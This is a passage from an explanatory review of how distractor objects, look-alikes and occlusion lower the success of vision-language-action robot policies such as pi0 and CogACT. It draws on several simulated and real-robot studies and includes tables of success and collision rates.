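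The wording of the instruction can change how much a look-alike distracts. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) tested $\pi_0$ on putting a spoon on a towel among objects that shared the spoon's category and form but differed in properties such as colour. One instruction named a green spoon, and the other a spoon with a green handle. Each percentage comes from 200 simulated episodes.

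| Number of look-alikes | "Green spoon" | "Spoon with green handle" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 3 | 68% | 64% |
| 4 | 75% | 57% |

The two instructions worked equally well with no look-alikes, but with four look-alikes the success rate was 18 points lower for the more complicated instruction. The rise from 68% to 75% in the other column could easily be due to chance.

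### The number of objects

Song and colleagues also varied the number of objects from 0 to 18, using either random objects or objects related to the target, such as forks and spatulas when the target was a spoon. The related objects reduced performance more. With 18 of them, $\pi_0$ put the spoon on the towel in only 43.0% of episodes.

To counter this, the researchers used a segmentation model to find the distractors and painted over them in the camera image. Success rose by 34.5 points to 77.5%. The objects were still on the table and just as much in the arm's way, so collisions cannot account for the gain. In scenes without look-alikes, the method raised success by only 2 to 4 points, so most of the gain must come from hiding the distractors.

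On another task, putting a carrot on a plate, adding a moderate number of objects slightly improved success, but adding more lowered it. Painting the objects out made the policies worse. Song and colleagues suggest that these policies had learned from scenes full of objects, so a nearly empty table was less like their training data.

*Distracted Robot* studies clutter on a larger scale, with 6,000 simulated scenes. Each scene uses one of six tasks, such as picking up a can or stacking cubes, and adds 1 to 12 household objects from a set of 61. The researchers left out distractors that would make the instruction ambiguous. They kept a gap between objects, left room around the target, and rejected scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden.

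The researchers give each scene a clutter score based on feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision that combines local variation in colour, contrast and orientation at several scales. A patterned table covered with objects of many colours scores high, and a plain table with one object scores low. The score combines measurements from the robot's camera and from a view from above, because a single view misses objects hidden behind others. They then selected scenes evenly across the range of scores.

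The table gives the results for the three VLAs that could attempt all six tasks.

| Policy | Original scenes | Cluttered scenes | Success in clutter without touching a distractor | Cluttered scenes with any contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% |
| $\pi_0$ | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% |

Success generally fell as the clutter score rose, though not steadily. The success of $\pi_0$ and CogACT dropped at first, stayed fairly level in the middle of the range and dropped again at the end, while SpatialVLA's was lowest about halfway. The score helps predict how hard a scene will be, but it can't be used to tell what makes the scene hard, because the number of objects, their colours, their arrangement and the texture of the table all contribute to it.

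Success fell as the first few distractors were added, then stayed roughly level after five. It may have levelled off because the researchers kept the space around the target fairly clear, so later objects mostly had to be placed further away. A policy with a fixed number of object slots might behave differently once there were more objects than slots.

Objects close to the target may continue to matter beyond that point. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) counted only distractors within a small radius of the target, in 1,000 simulated indoor scenes. Every policy's success rate fell almost steadily as this number rose, and with five or more nearby distractors it was less than half the rate with none. The best policy succeeded in only 18% of episodes, although a planner with full knowledge of the scene solved all of them. In a sample of 200 scenes, going for the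 wrong object explained almost the entire drop in success from sparse to crowded scenes. Many of the nearby distractors also partly hid the target, so the count doesn't separate the effect of crowding from that of occlusion.

The number of irrelevant objects can matter even when the policy receives no image. In a real-robot experiment in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, the success rate of plain imitation fell from 75% to 30% as distractors were added, a drop of about 14.5 points per distractor. With regularization, it fell by about 5.5 points per distractor, a trend too weak to distinguish from no change.

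Policies also differ in which scenes they fail. In *Distracted Robot*, CogACT and $\pi_0$ performed almost equally well on average, but $\pi_0$ succeeded in only about 45% of the scenes where CogACT did. In about 67% of the scenes, at least one of the three policies succeeded. Some of this disagreement may be chance, since the same policy can succeed on one attempt at a scene and fail on another. Still, whether a scene distracts one policy is a poor predictor of whether it will distract another.

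### Collisions and hidden targets

The fall of $\pi_0$ from 71% to 47% in *Distracted Robot* reflects more than distraction. The researchers count any contact with a distractor as a collision, and there were many. Collisions therefore include both cases where the arm brushes past a box on the way to the can and cases where it picks up the box by mistake.

The published rates show that the policies often succeeded despite touching a distractor. $\pi_0$ succeeded in 47.0% of the cluttered scenes but did so without touching a distractor in only 9.3%, so it touched one in about 80% of its successes. The same calculation gives about 87% for its failures. The figures are 65% of successes and 69% of failures for SpatialVLA, and 79% and 95% for CogACT. Contact was therefore nearly as common in success as in failure for $\pi_0$ and SpatialVLA, so collisions alone are unlikely to explain their losses,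 though they may explain more of CogACT's.

Some of the recorded failures are clear cases of confusion, in which the robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, or a blue tin of meat instead of a green drink can. Others have no obvious cause, as when the gripper repeatedly took hold of the right can and let it go. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures confusion more directly, as the share of grasp attempts that go to the wrong object. In simple scenes, $\pi_{0.5}$ correctly rejected a look-alike in 85% of trials, but on a crowded desk the policies tended to grasp any conspicuous object within reach.

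The other complication is that some targets are hidden. For $\pi_0$, *Distracted Robot* reports 12.4% for scenes with occlusion and 34.6% for scenes without it. These add up to its total success rate of 47.0%, so they must be successes as a percentage of all scenes, not success rates within each group. If fewer scenes had a hidden target than a visible one, comparing the two figures would greatly exaggerate the effect of occlusion.

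The study's plot of success rate against how much of the target was hidden is a better guide. Success dropped steeply until about 20% of the target was hidden, then levelled off for most policies, with $\pi_0$ settling at a higher rate than CogACT. SpatialVLA's success rate fell to zero at the highest level of occlusion.

Hiding a fifth of an object is unlikely to make it unrecognisable. An object that covers part of the target is also close to it in the image, and may be in the gripper's way. The study did not test a neutral patch of the same size, so it cannot separate these effects. The masks in *LIBERO-VPro* hide the target without adding an obstacle, and they lowered the success rate of $\pi_0$ by only 11.5 points, from 92.5% to 81.0%. But the layouts were familiar, so the policy could have relied on memory.

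### Training on cluttered scenes

The most direct remedy is to include distractors in the demonstrations. *Distracted Robot* tested this on a real UR5e arm with the $\pi_0$ policy. It first fine-tuned the policy on 42 demonstrations of each of four skills, with only the task objects on the table, and tested it in 216 scenes with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors. For a second version, it added 45 cluttered demonstrations of each skill, arranged differently from the test scenes.

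| | Clean demonstrations only | With cluttered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 47% | 65% |
| Success without touching a distractor | 33% | 48% |
| Scenes with any contact | 38% | 27% |
| Scenes with a failed grasp | 29% | 23% |

The 47% here happens to match the simulated result for $\pi_0$, but it comes from a different robot and different scenes. Cluttered demonstrations raised success by 18 points and reduced contact by 11 points, but failed grasps by only 6. The researchers doubt that more data alone would solve the problem, because the gain was limited even with a fixed set of distractor types.

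The extra demonstrations also more than doubled the amount of training data, so some of the gain could come from having more examples of each skill, regardless of which objects were on the table. Training another copy of the policy with 45 extra clean demonstrations would have separated the two effects.

Training on more varied scenes helps with some changes more than others. *LIBERO-Plus* trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with changed object layouts. The layout score combines added objects with moved targets, so it does not show which of the two remained difficult.
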